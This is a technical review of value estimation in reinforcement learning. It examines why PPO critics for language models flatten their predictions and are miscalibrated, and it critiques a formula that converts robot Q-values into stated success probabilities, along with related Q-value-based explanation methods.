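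The group average was off by 0.164 on average. Critics that had not yet trained on the test data were off by 0.161 or 0.169, depending on how much their targets relied on bootstrapping. Critics tested on their own training data were off by 0.152 or 0.158, but that comparison favours them. The critics' predictions also differed little from the group averages. Coming this close on unseen data is respectable, since the group average requires 40 real attempts at each problem. But it also means that the critics add almost no information about how a particular attempt is going.

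With only 20 continuations per state, noise alone could make a perfect critic appear off by up to 0.09 on average. Noise adds more to the measured error of an accurate method than of an inaccurate one, so differences between methods look smaller on the benchmark than they are. Some differences are still visible. A simple rule that groups answers by the numbers they have produced so far had an error of 0.136 against the same reference, though it brought no improvement on science questions.

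Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, used a more precise reference, the success rate over 128 to 256 continuations sampled from each of 19 intermediate points in 64 answers. This rate often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's prediction hardly moved or moved in the opposite direction. They call this *value flattening*. During training, the critic became better at separating successful answers from failed ones, but its predictions varied less and less within each answer, so it had resolution between answers but very little within them.

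A still simpler test is whether the prediction moves in the same direction as the measured chance of success. In *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the predictions of PPO's critic did so 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one answer, the model wrote a correct step and then wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. The model's chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

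When the true change is tiny, its measured direction is nearly random, which pulls any critic's score towards 50%. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated a comparison, with the language model held fixed, using only changes that were clearly distinguishable from sampling noise. A standard critic was still right about the direction only 51% of the time.

### Why squared error favours flat predictions

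Li and colleagues trace part of the flattening to the way the critic trains. Every state in an answer has the same target, the final outcome $R$. If $v_t$ is the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average over all positions in the answer, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{mean}_t\big[(R - v_t)^2\big] \;=\; (R-\bar v)^2 \;+\; \operatorname{Var}_t(v_t).$$

The first part depends only on the average prediction. The second is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so any change in the prediction adds to the loss. Suppose an answer fails and the critic predicts 0.8 halfway through and 0.2 near the end. The loss is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. A critic that predicted 0.5 both times would have a lower loss, 0.25, even though the first critic's predictions moved toward the correct value of 0.

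This penalty does not by itself make flat predictions optimal, because squared error averaged over many answers is still lowest when the critic predicts the true probabilities. Suppose half of all answers to a problem succeed, and a single step decides whether each one does. The true value is 0.5 before that step and either 0 or 1 after it. A critic that predicts these values has an average loss of 0.125 over the two positions, half of which is the variance term. A critic that always predicts 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25.

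Flat predictions have lower average squared error when the critic cannot distinguish correct decisive steps from incorrect ones. If its prediction moves to 0.8 or 0.2 after the step and the direction is correct only half the time, the average squared error there is 0.34, compared with 0.25 for staying at 0.5. The flat prediction is also calibrated, because half of these answers succeed. The decomposition therefore explains why such a critic makes flat predictions, but it does not explain why the critic cannot distinguish the steps.

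Li and colleagues identify redundancy as the second cause. Neighbouring states differ by a single token, so the network represents them similarly, and training on them changes its parameters in similar directions. Thousands of training targets from one answer therefore carry much less information than thousands of independent targets would, and they make neighbouring predictions more alike.

Their remedy is to train the critic at only three points, at 30%, 60% and 90% of each answer's length, with one more near the end of long answers. This reduced the squared error in the critic's within-answer pattern by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. The average score of a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics tests rose from 37.6% to 45.6%. With 16 or 64 training points per answer, most of the benefit disappeared. Three randomly placed points gave 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO.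 Random placement also limits the variance penalty to three positions, so a smaller penalty can't explain the whole improvement, and the location of the points evidently matters too.

Li and colleagues also looked for flattening outside language, in the game FrozenLake. An agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal, and chance affects its moves. It earns 1 at the goal and 0 if it falls into a hole or runs out of time, so each cell's value is again a chance of success. As they enlarged the grid, the critic's predictions became smoother across cells and less accurate, so flattening also occurs outside text. But they used the same training settings for every grid size, so the critic may have had too little training for the larger grids.

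### Giving the critic more to work with

A larger network may not help a critic that cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained standard critics with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model, with ten training runs at each size. The average error was nearly the same at every size, though individual runs varied considerably.

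They argue that the obstacle is partly computational. A standard critic reads the unfinished answer and outputs a number in a single pass, which allows only a fixed number of sequential operations. Theorists have constructed tasks whose values probably cannot be computed this way, however wide the network is. This worst-case result does not show that school or competition mathematics contains such tasks, but it does motivate an experiment in which Shan and colleagues let the critic write out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. The prompt also includes the size and recent success rate of the model whose answer the critic is assessing.

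These *generative* critics had lower errors at every size, and their errors fell as the network grew. They were also better at finding the best of several possible continuations:

| Options | Random choice | Standard critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

The standard critic beat chance here, unlike PPO's critic for most of its training in the *VinePPO* experiment. The two studies used different models, and the critics here had trained on a fixed policy, whose values are easier to learn than those of a policy that keeps changing.

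General ability is not enough to predict these values. When Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the same estimates, its mean squared error was 0.164 without the extra information about the model and 0.129 with it. Their trained eight-billion-parameter critic reached 0.051. A strong model may recognise a promising solution but misjudge how often a weaker model will complete it.

Wang and colleagues changed how the critic builds up its predictions. Their method uses the odds of success, $V/(1-V)$. For a fixed policy, Bayes' rule implies that after the model writes token $a$ in state $s$ and reaches $s'$,

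$$\log\frac{V(s')}{1-V(s')} - \log\frac{V(s)}{1-V(s)} = \log\frac{\Pr(a \mid s,\ \text{success})}{\Pr(a \mid s,\ \text{failure})}.$$

If the chance of success is 0.5 and the next token appears in 30% of the continuations that succeed but only 10% of those that fail, the token triples the odds of success from 1 to 3 and raises the chance to 0.75. A standard critic predicts each value separately. TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds these numbers from the start of the answer, and converts the sum into a probability. The critic still trains only on final outcomes, and nothing guarantees that its numbers match the true ratios.

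With the language model held fixed, this critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. For the clearer changes, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. When each critic trained alongside its own model, TPPO's lead grew to between 3.9 and 6.8 percentage points at the last four of five checkpoints. The eight-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 37.5% to 45.9%. A policy can therefore improve this much while its critic is still wrong about the direction of many changes.

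### Too high on likely failures, too low on likely successes

*Start Classifying* (2026) measures calibration more directly. Its main test uses 7,680 unfinished answers to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 256 continuations of each. A standard PPO critic, trained with squared error, overestimated the chance of success when the true chance was near 0 and underestimated it when the true chance was near 1.

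This pattern alone does not prove miscalibration. The coarse critic in the earlier table was perfectly calibrated, but it predicted 0.2 where the true chance was 0.1 and 0.8 where it was 0.9. Any critic that cannot fully separate good states from bad ones will show such errors when states are grouped by their true chance. Testing calibration requires grouping them by prediction, as in the expected calibration error.

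The paper's alternative, HL-Gauss, turns the prediction into a classification. It divides the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 narrow bins, and the critic predicts a probability for each. For a correct answer, the training target is a narrow bell curve around 1, with about half its weight in the bin that contains 1 and most of the rest in the two neighbouring bins. A wrong answer has a similar curve around 0. If $q_i$ is the target's weight in bin $i$ and $p_i$ the critic's prediction, the loss for one state is the cross-entropy

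$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{101} q_i \log p_i.$$

The loss is smallest when the predicted weights match the average target. For a state with a 70% chance of success, the best prediction puts about 70% of the weight near 1 and 30% near 0. The value is the mean of this distribution, about 0.7, and PPO uses it as before. HL-Gauss therefore has essentially the same ideal prediction as squared error, but the network learns it differently. The paper offers only a tentative explanation of why this helps.

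Compared with the standard critic, HL-Gauss reduced the Brier score by 19.4% and the expected calibration error by 18.4%. The largest gap in any bin fell from 0.42 to 0.30, which is still far too large for a percentage that someone might act on. The Brier score improved most where the true chance of success was between 0 and 0.5, falling from 0.296 to 0.121. The number of states makes these results look more precise than they are, because all the states come from the 30 problems of one year's competition.

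The paper also reports average advantages, from which we can calculate the average predictions, since the advantage is the outcome minus the prediction. After 300 training steps, the standard critic's advantages averaged −0.597 for failed answers and +0.227 for correct ones, so its predictions must have averaged about 0.60 and 0.77. With HL-Gauss, the advantages averaged −0.466 and +0.458, so the predictions averaged about 0.47 and 0.54.

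*Start Classifying* treats the near-equal average sizes of the HL-Gauss advantages for correct and failed answers as a sign of a balanced critic, but a calibrated critic should produce equal sizes only if half the answers succeed. If a share $p$ succeeds, calibration requires the advantages to cancel overall, so the average for failures must be $p/(1-p)$ times as large as the average for successes. The standard critic's ratio of 2.63 would be right if 72% of answers succeeded, and the HL-Gauss ratio of 1.02 if about 50% did. Both trained models solved only about 35% of AIME 2024 problems per attempt, although the advantage analysis leaves out problems that a model always or never solved. The standard critic's estimates were therefore probably too high on average, and those of HL-Gauss much less so. The gap between correct and failed answers was also smaller with HL-Gauss (0.08 instead of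 0.18), which suggests that its calibration was better mostly because its estimates were lower overall, not because it separated good answers from bad ones more sharply.

### A different error from Q-learning's

These critics' training targets do not include the maximum over actions that inflates Q-learning's estimates. The critics train on the outcomes of answers the model wrote, so lucky and unlucky runs appear in the data about as often as they occur. Their errors mostly pull predictions towards an average, so the predicted chance of success is too high for answers that are almost certain to fail and too low for correct answers that are nearly finished. This flattening also appears when the targets contain no bootstrapping.

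This average comes from the training problems, so a critic will tend to overestimate success on harder problems and underestimate it on easier ones. This may be why the standard critic overestimated on AIME. Subtracting a constant can't correct errors in both directions. Even a correction fitted to real outcomes can only replace each predicted value with another. If the critic gives 0.6 both to an answer that will almost certainly succeed and to one that contains a fatal mistake, both will still have the same value after the correction.

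### Finished answers and unfamiliar questions

PPO critics predict success much better when the answer is complete. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics and used the critic's value at the last token as the model's confidence. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the calibration error was 0.061, by a measure that smooths over neighbouring predictions instead of sorting them into bins. The Brier score was 0.141, whereas always predicting the model's success rate of 38.7% would give 0.237. A model with the same standard training had a calibration error of 0.560 when it stated its confidence in words.

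At the last token, the solution is complete, so the critic only has to estimate whether it is correct, not predict how the model will continue. Wu and colleagues found that, before that point, the value fell when the model reached a contradiction or resorted to guessing, not at the earlier mistake that caused the problem. A sudden drop therefore doesn't reliably mark the faulty step, and may even occur at a correct step in which the model detects its own error.

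The critic was well calibrated on finished mathematics answers but not on obscure factual questions. Wu and colleagues applied it, without further training, to a set of such questions called SimpleQA. The model answered only 3.1% of them correctly, and the critic's calibration error was 0.665. With so few correct answers, an error that large can only come from overestimation, so the average prediction must have been about 0.7. The critic still gave correct answers higher values than wrong ones 73% of the time, compared with 88% on BeyondAIME.

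Tests on unfamiliar problems can also make a critic look better than it is. In the experiments of Shan and colleagues, the standard critic's mean squared error was 0.067 on problems like those in its training data, 0.131 on an easier set and 0.052 on AIME 2024. The untrained model rarely solves AIME problems, so most true chances of success there are near 0, and even a critic that always predicted 0 would have a small error. The generative critic's error on the same problems was 0.025, so a critic could learn more about them than the standard one did.

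## Turning a Q-value into a stated probability of success

A critic for a language model should output a probability of success directly, but a household robot usually has only Q-values, which combine the chance of success with the time it takes and the size of the rewards. Cruz and colleagues convert these values into percentages with a short logarithmic formula called the introspection formula. Later papers applied it to a video game, a drone and a racing car.

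### The formula, step by step

The derivation starts with an agent that earns a single reward, $R$, for completing its task. If the reward comes after $n$ steps of delay, discounting shrinks it to

$$Q \approx R\,\gamma^{n}.$$

Here $n = 0$ means that the very next action completes the task. Solving for $n$ gives an estimated distance to the goal:

$$n \approx \log_\gamma \frac{Q}{R}.$$

The next step turns this distance into a probability:

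$$\hat P = (1-\sigma)\left(\frac{n}{2\log_\gamma 10} + 1\right).$$

The parameter $\sigma$ describes how often a movement goes astray. It is 0 if the robot always reaches the room it aims for, and 0.1 in a second version of the six-room task. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $\log_\gamma 10$ is negative, so the probability falls as the distance grows. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second bracket equals $1 - n/43.7$, and each further step costs 2.3 percentage points. A change of logarithm base removes $n$ and $\gamma$ from the expression:

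$$\hat P = (1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac12 \log_{10}\frac{Q}{R} + 1\right).$$

Finally, the method replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.

The test with the physical robot produced a Q-value of 0.744. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimated distance is 2.8 steps and the formula gives a 93.6% probability of success, slightly less than the 95.8% in the robot's explanation.

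Cruz and colleagues want explanations for people who know nothing about machine learning and who mostly ask "why?" and "why not?". A probability of reaching the goal answers both questions in everyday terms. They also want to save memory, because a record of everything the robot has done grows with every episode, and a separately learned table of success probabilities doubles the storage. The formula needs no storage beyond the Q-values, and it works with any agent that has them, at any point in training. In the sorting task, where the state is a camera image, estimating the probability separately would have required a second neural network.

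### What the derivation assumes

The starting equation holds only if success is certain. An agent that will earn $R$ with probability $p$ after $n$ steps of delay has a Q-value of $pR\gamma^n$, which equals $R\gamma^n$ only when $p = 1$. If the equation is true, the correct probability is therefore 100% at every distance, but the formula gives a lower probability for each additional step.

No argument about risk supports this decrease. Cruz and colleagues explain that they chose a base-10 logarithm because its curve fits the results of their two other methods, and that they added 1 and multiplied by ½ to move the curve into a plausible range. A more distant goal can also be riskier to reach. Suppose success is 20 steps of delay away and each step carries a 1% risk of fatal failure. The chance of success is then $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, but the Q-value is 0.099 and the formula gives 50%.

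The result also depends on the discount factor, which a designer usually chooses to make learning work. If success is certain after a delay of 44 steps, the formula gives 0% with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 90% with $\gamma = 0.99$, even though the robot may behave identically in both cases.

The factor $1-\sigma$ is the same for a route of three moves and a route of thirty, although the longer route would be far more dangerous if every slip were fatal. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula can never give more than 90%, even if the robot recovers from every slip and always reaches its goal. Q-values learned in an environment with slips already reflect them, so the factor counts them a second time.

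Penalties cause a different problem. With the penalty for leaving the floor, an action with an even chance of immediate success has a Q-value of 0, which the formula converts to 0% instead of 50%. Negative Q-values have no logarithm, so the formula cannot convert the −0.181 in Cruz and colleagues' own example.

### Different chances, same Q-value

The main problem, which better constants would not solve, is that a discounted Q-value depends on both the probability of success and the delay before it. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, certain success after 20 steps of delay has a Q-value of 0.122. An action that succeeds immediately with a probability of 12.2% and otherwise fails for good has the same Q-value. Any function of the Q-value alone must therefore give both situations the same probability of success, which will be wrong by at least 43.9 percentage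 points in one of them.

The introspection formula gives both 54%. Here is what it gives in some other simple cases, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $R = 1$ and $\sigma = 0$:

| Situation | True chance of success | Q-value | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain success after 10 steps of delay | 100% | 0.349 | 77% |
| Certain success after 20 steps of delay | 100% | 0.122 | 54% |
| Certain success after 44 steps of delay | 100% | 0.0097 | 0% |
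| Immediate success or failure | 50% | 0.5 | 85% |
| Immediate success or failure | 10% | 0.1 | 50% |
| Immediate success or failure | 1% | 0.01 | 0% |

The formula underestimates the probability of distant successes and overestimates the probability of success for most immediate gambles. Its largest overestimate for an immediate gamble is 45 percentage points, when it turns a 22% chance into 67%.

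A function of the Q-value could still be calibrated. For a Q-value of 0.122, it would give the average success rate of all cases with that value. If the two situations were equally common, that average would be 56%, and the formula's 54% would be nearly right. If only one case in ten were the distant but certain success, the average would be 21%. The right percentage therefore depends on how often the robot meets each situation, which a fixed formula does not take into account.

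More can be inferred if the length of the task is limited. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents that receive 1 at the end of an episode if they have met their goal and 0 otherwise. If the final reward comes after at most $H$ steps of delay, the expected discounted return lies between $\gamma^H p$ and $p$. Rearranged for a correct Q-value, this gives

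$$Q \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{Q}{\gamma^{H}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 5$, a Q-value of 0.122 means a chance of success between 12% and 21%. The formula's 54% is far outside this range. With $H = 20$, the upper limit is 100%, so the Q-value rules out only chances below 12%.

Adalat and colleagues also show that an exact conversion exists if every episode has the same length $H$. The expected return is then $\gamma^H p$, so dividing the Q-value by $\gamma^H$ gives the probability $p$. They recommend $\gamma = 1$ for maximising the probability itself, or a discount factor of at least $(1-\xi)^{1/H}$ to keep the difference between return and probability below $\xi$. For a difference of at most 5 percentage points over 20 steps, $\gamma$ must be at least 0.9975.

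High values are more informative than low ones. *SUN* (2026), a paper on agents that seek out unfamiliar states, proves a lower bound on the chance of success when the episode ends on reaching the goal. If the goal's discounted value is $V$, the chance of reaching it after at most $n$ steps of delay is at least $V - \gamma^{n+1}$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ and $n = 20$, a value of 0.8 guarantees a 69% chance, but a value of 0.122 guarantees only 1%.

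A robot could also report the Q-value without converting it. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* interprets discounting as the possibility of a random interruption. Under that interpretation, 12.2% is correct in both situations as the chance of succeeding before an interruption.

### How the formula treats errors in the Q-value

All of these examples use exact Q-values, but trained agents often overestimate them. Under the formula, doubling a Q-value adds 15 percentage points to the stated probability, regardless of the starting point, until the result reaches 100%. An error of a given size therefore has less effect on promising actions, whose Q-values are already high. If an agent estimates a true Q-value of 0.8 as 0.9, the stated probability rises only from 95% to 98%.

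The same error has a much larger effect on a poor action. An overestimate of 0.1 turns a Q-value of 0.01 into 0.11, which raises the stated chance of success from 0% to 52%. The formula is therefore least reliable for poor actions, which are often the ones people have in mind when they ask why the robot did not take some other action. At the top of the scale, any Q-value above $R$ becomes 100%, so a reader cannot tell whether it is slightly or enormously too high.

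### The evidence from the six rooms

Cruz and colleagues trained 20 agents for 300 episodes and compared the formula with a success rate calculated from counts. For each room and action, this rate is the number of times the robot took the action in successful episodes, divided by the total number of times it took the action in that room. They treat this rate as the most accurate of their three methods because it comes directly from what the robot did.

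In the version without slips, the mean squared error between the formula and the count was 0.0095 for going left from the first room, 0.0065 for going right and 0.0083 for staying. Taking square roots gives typical gaps of 8 to 10 percentage points. In the version with slips, the gaps were 7 to 8 points. As a control, Cruz and colleagues added 20% random noise to the count. The noisy count was off by 14 to 16 points in the version without slips. The formula's error was smaller than the control's, but still more than half as large.

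The formula's results also correlated strongly with the count over the course of training. This is weak evidence that their magnitudes match, because two curves that rise together as the robot learns will correlate even if one is always half as high as the other.

A more basic problem is that the count includes every episode since the start of training, when the robot often walked off the floor, so it does not measure the success rate of the current policy. Suppose a robot succeeds in 20% of its first 100 episodes and 95% of the next 200, and takes a given action once in each episode. The count then gives 70%, although the robot now succeeds 95% of the time. Old experience loses its influence on Q-values much faster. With the learning rate of 0.3 that Cruz and colleagues used, an old estimate has a weight of only 3% after ten further updates. An accurate estimate of the current chance of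 success should therefore differ from the count during most of training, and close agreement between the two would suggest that the estimate is inaccurate.

The count also reflects exploration, because the robot chose its actions partly at random throughout training. The formula's estimates of the chance of success at the start ended up close to those from the count and the learned probability table, at around 90%. In the version without slips, a robot that stopped exploring and always took a shortest route would reach the table every time.

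Cruz and colleagues chose the formula's constants to make its curve fit the other two methods, so its agreement with them in the same building is partly a result of that fitting. The formula's output also depends on the length of the route. Suppose the robot reaches the table by the shortest route 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the floor on its second move. Its Q-value at the start is $0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.639$, and the formula correctly gives 90%. If the route took 21 moves instead of three and the robot still reached the table 90% of the time, the Q-value would be 0.019 and the formula would give 14%.

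The formula was much less accurate for a bad action in room 1, where turning left takes the robot off the floor unless it slips. For turning right, the formula gave a probability of success of 85.9%, close to the 86.9% found by counting. For turning left, it gave 22.7%, almost five times the counted 4.8%. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the larger deviation but still regard the approximation as successful. The average Q-value for turning left was also surprisingly high, at 0.12. With a penalty of 1 for leaving the floor, an action that fails about 95% of the time should have a value of around −0.9. The robot may have taken this action too rarely to learn its value.

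### A sorting arm whose Q-values add up to 1

In the sorting task, Cruz and colleagues tested only the formula. After 300 episodes, it could be used to explain that the arm grabbed an object because this gave it a 59% chance of sorting everything, compared with 38% for moving left. The researchers did not compare either figure with how often the arm sorted everything.

The figures are hard to interpret because of the network's last layer. It is a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, but expected returns need not add up to 1. If each object takes three of the 18 steps in a perfect run, the true Q-value of the first grab is 1.12 with $\gamma = 0.9$, which is higher than the network can output. Even with this exact Q-value, the formula would give a perfect arm a 79% chance of success.

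The softmax also explains much of what the arm reported. During training, the Q-value for grabbing rose from 0.25 to about 0.45. The softmax gives each of the four actions 0.25 when the network does not distinguish between them. With $R = 3$, the total reward for a perfect run, the formula turns 0.25 into 46%, so an arm that had learned nothing would report a 46% chance of success for every action. The final value of 0.45 for grabbing left 0.55 for the other three actions, or about 0.18 each on average. The formula turns 0.45 into 59% and 0.18 into 39%. The 38% reported for moving left is therefore close to the 39% that would result if the network gave grabbing a higher value and the other three actions equal values.

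These figures also depend on what counts as $R$. Cruz and colleagues define it as the reward for completing the task, which could mean the total of 3 or the 1 that the arm earns for the last object. The published percentages match $R = 3$. With $R = 1$, each would be 24 points higher.

### Space Invaders and the choice of R

The choice of $R$ matters even more in a game without a single final reward. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task*, Ayala, Cruz and colleagues (2021) applied the formula to Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at a swarm of alien ships. They replaced the terminal reward with the largest reward the agent can get in a single step. They trained nine agents for 50 million steps each, and all nine learned to destroy the swarm.

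At the end of training, the six actions at the start of the game had average Q-values between 6.85 and 7.15, which the formula converted to probabilities of success between 67.8% and 68.8%. This implies failure in almost one game out of three, although all the agents had mastered the task. Ayala and colleagues did not report how many games ended with the swarm destroyed, so we cannot measure the error exactly.

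The paper does not state the value of $R$, but we can calculate it from the published numbers. A Q-value of 6.85 becomes 67.8% only if $R$ is about 30, and a Q-value of 7.15 and 68.8% give the same answer. Ships in the top row of the swarm are worth 30 points. However, an extra ship that sometimes crosses the top of the screen is worth 200, so by the paper's own definition $R$ should be 200. A further possibility is that the agents never saw these points at all, because many Atari agents train on clipped rewards that count every hit as 1. The three choices give very different percentages for a Q-value of 7:

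| Value of R | Where it comes from | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Extra ship, in screen points | 27% |
| 30 | Top row of the swarm, in screen points | 68% |
| 1 | Any hit, with clipped rewards | 100% |

The agents probably trained on clipped rewards. Ayala and colleagues used Rainbow, an algorithm that combines six improvements to DQN, with "all the recommended parameters". *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) lists these parameters, which include clipping rewards to between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, and a range of −10 to 10 for predicted returns.

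The size of the Q-values also suggests that the rewards were clipped. In clipped units, a value of 7 corresponds to hitting a ship about once every 14 decisions, which is plausible for a competent player. In screen points, the same play would be worth at least 35, because the lowest-scoring ship earns 5, and a network restricted to values of at most 10 could not represent 35. If the rewards were clipped, the formula divided a Q-value in one unit by a reward in another, so the 68% has no meaning. With matching units, the formula would give all six actions a stated chance of 100%.

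A success rate of 100% might be closer to the truth, but only by accident. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent trained with clipped rewards maximises how often it is rewarded instead of the sum of its rewards. The Q-value then reflects how quickly the agent hits ships, not whether it will destroy the whole swarm. Rainbow's recommended settings also treat losing a life as the end of an episode during training, although the player has three lives. An agent that shoots quickly and dies early could have the same Q-value as one that shoots slowly and clears the screen.

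Ayala and colleagues were disappointed that the six probabilities differed by only one percentage point, which makes them unsuitable for explaining why the agent did not choose another action. They suspect that the agent can complete the task after any first action. This is plausible because each choice lasts only four frames and the agent can usually correct it. If they are right, the correct success probabilities would also be nearly equal, and a person who wants to know why the agent fired instead of moving would need another kind of explanation.

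### Scaling the Q-values of each state

Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, trained a simulated drone to find a mailbox in a square of 40 by 40 metres. The drone earned 100 for finding the mailbox and lost 100 for trying to leave the square or running out of time. It also earned or lost 1 for each move towards or away from the mailbox. Some of its Q-values were negative, so Schroeter and colleagues scaled them before applying the formula:

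$$Q_{\text{norm}}(s,a) = \frac{\big(Q(s,a) - Q_{\min}\big)(R - b)}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}}.$$

Here $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest Q-values observed for any action in the state, and $b$ is a small constant. Because the formula then divides by $R$, the size of the reward almost cancels out, leaving the action's position between the worst and best values for that state.

This removes the information needed to estimate a probability of success. Suppose a drone almost always fails, and its four actions have Q-values of −90, −92, −95 and −100. If these include the extremes for the state, the scaled formula gives roughly 100%, 95%, 85% and 0%. It would give the same percentages for a drone that almost always succeeds and has Q-values of 90, 88, 85 and 80. Every action in the upper half of the range receives at least 85%, however often the drone fails.

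Near the bottom-right corner, the trained drones' estimated chance of success was 97% for moving left and 88% for moving right. This order is sensible, because moving right leads towards the edge. Schroeter and colleagues attribute the high percentages to the simplicity of the task and to the fact that one wrong move does not end the episode. Both may be true, but the scaling would produce a high percentage for the best action anyway. They concede in their conclusion that a drone that has failed to learn the task might still produce large success probabilities. They averaged the results over five drones and did not report how often these found the mailbox.

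Portugal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated racing car in *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment*. They found that the formula's upper limit of 100% interfered with part of their results. The car's Q-values were large, with 80 as a typical example. They therefore removed the limit and rescaled the unrestricted outputs so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1.

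After 500 episodes, the rescaled Q-values averaged 62% over the car's twelve possible actions, while a separately trained network gave 75%. Portugal and colleagues read these numbers as the chance of finishing the track, but they did not compare either one with the laps the car completed. Rescaling also makes each percentage depend on the other outputs in the collection. If a car improved from very bad to bad, its latest outputs could be among the highest and therefore close to 100%.

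### Does the formula work as a ranking?

One can defend the formula as a way to communicate a ranking in familiar terms. The percentage rises with the Q-value, so it keeps the agent's order of preference within a state, except where capping it at 0% or 100% creates ties. If a robot takes the action with the highest Q-value and explains that it went right because right had the higher percentage, the explanation accurately gives the reason for its choice. This can fail during training, when the robot in the six rooms sometimes chose the action with the lower value. Most explanations in these papers are comparisons of this kind, and a later user study by Cruz and others found that non-experts prefer them to raw Q-values.

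The defence works for the agent's preferences but not for its chances of success. In the earlier choice between certain success on the eighth step and an immediate 60% chance, the formula gives 84% and 89% respectively. The robot would explain that it chose the action with the better chance of success, when it had turned down certain success for a 60% chance. *DeepLTL* (2024) describes a milder case, in which an agent that maximises discounted return gives up certain success for a 99% chance.

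If all episodes have the same length, Adalat and colleagues' result implies that correct Q-values rank actions exactly by their chance of success. If the length varies, with a maximum delay of $H$ steps, their bounds imply that one action is more likely to succeed than another when its Q-value is more than $\gamma^{-H}$ times as large. In the introspection formula with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0$, that is a gap of more than 2.3 percentage points for each step of possible delay, so a gap of 23 points would be enough in a task with at most ten steps of delay. The 21-point gap between 59% and 38% in the sorting task would not be enough, even if that task had a single final reward and the arm's Q-values were exact.

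People use percentages for more than comparing two actions. Someone might take over from a robot whenever its stated chance of success falls below 70%, or send whichever of two robots reports the higher number. The first decision depends on the size of the number, and the second compares agents that may have different rewards, discount factors and errors. A ranking of actions within one state supports neither decision. If only the ranking is justified, the robot can report that it rated going right above going left, and leave out the percentages.

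## What miscalibration does to other explanations, and to their listeners

Researchers have built several kinds of explanation from Q-values besides percentages. These explanations identify the moments that mattered, split a value into reasons, mark the parts of the input behind a choice, or compare the chosen action with a rejected one. Some still work when every value is far too high, while others change when someone merely rescales the rewards.

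### What each method needs from the values

Nobody can watch an agent in every situation, so Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, make short video summaries of the moments that matter most. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

They tested the method on three agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. Forty people watched five-clip summaries of two agents at a time and chose which agent would play on their behalf. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with clips selected by importance as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses the method as a baseline.

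Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves the gaps between actions unchanged. Multiplying every value by ten makes every gap ten times larger, so the same states still rank highest. Stretching some values more than others can change which states are selected, even if all the values stay in order. Suppose the two actions in one state have values of 1.0 and 0.8, and those in another have 0.30 and 0.15. The first state has the larger gap, 0.20 against 0.15. If we replace each value with its square root, the gaps become 0.11 and 0.16, and the second state looks more important.

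Noise can also make a trivial moment look important. If four actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the average gap between the highest and lowest estimates is 0.12. Amir and Amir suspect that poorly trained agents judge importance badly because their Q-values are less accurate. The lowest Q-value in a state is especially doubtful, because it belongs to an action the agent rarely takes.

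Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, explain a preference by its reasons. Their agent learns a separate Q-value $Q_c$ for each type of reward, and these add up to the total. The reasons for preferring $a_1$ to $a_2$ are the differences

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2).$$

If there are many reward types, the method shows only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. It then adds the fewest disadvantages that make every advantage in the set necessary.

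Suppose a robot prefers going right to going left. It estimates that going right is better by 0.4 for reaching the table, 0.3 for avoiding collisions and 0.1 for speed, and worse by 0.5 for battery use and 0.1 for noise. The disadvantages total 0.6, so the explanation needs both reaching the table and avoiding collisions, which total 0.7. It also names battery use, because that disadvantage alone outweighs the 0.4 for reaching the table. If the true difference in battery use were only 0.2, reaching the table would outweigh the disadvantages by itself. Going right would still be the better choice, but the explanation would have included avoiding collisions unnecessarily.

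This kind of explanation can be wrong even when the total is perfectly accurate. If the table component is 0.3 too high and the battery component 0.3 too low, the errors cancel, and calibration tests of the total would not detect them.

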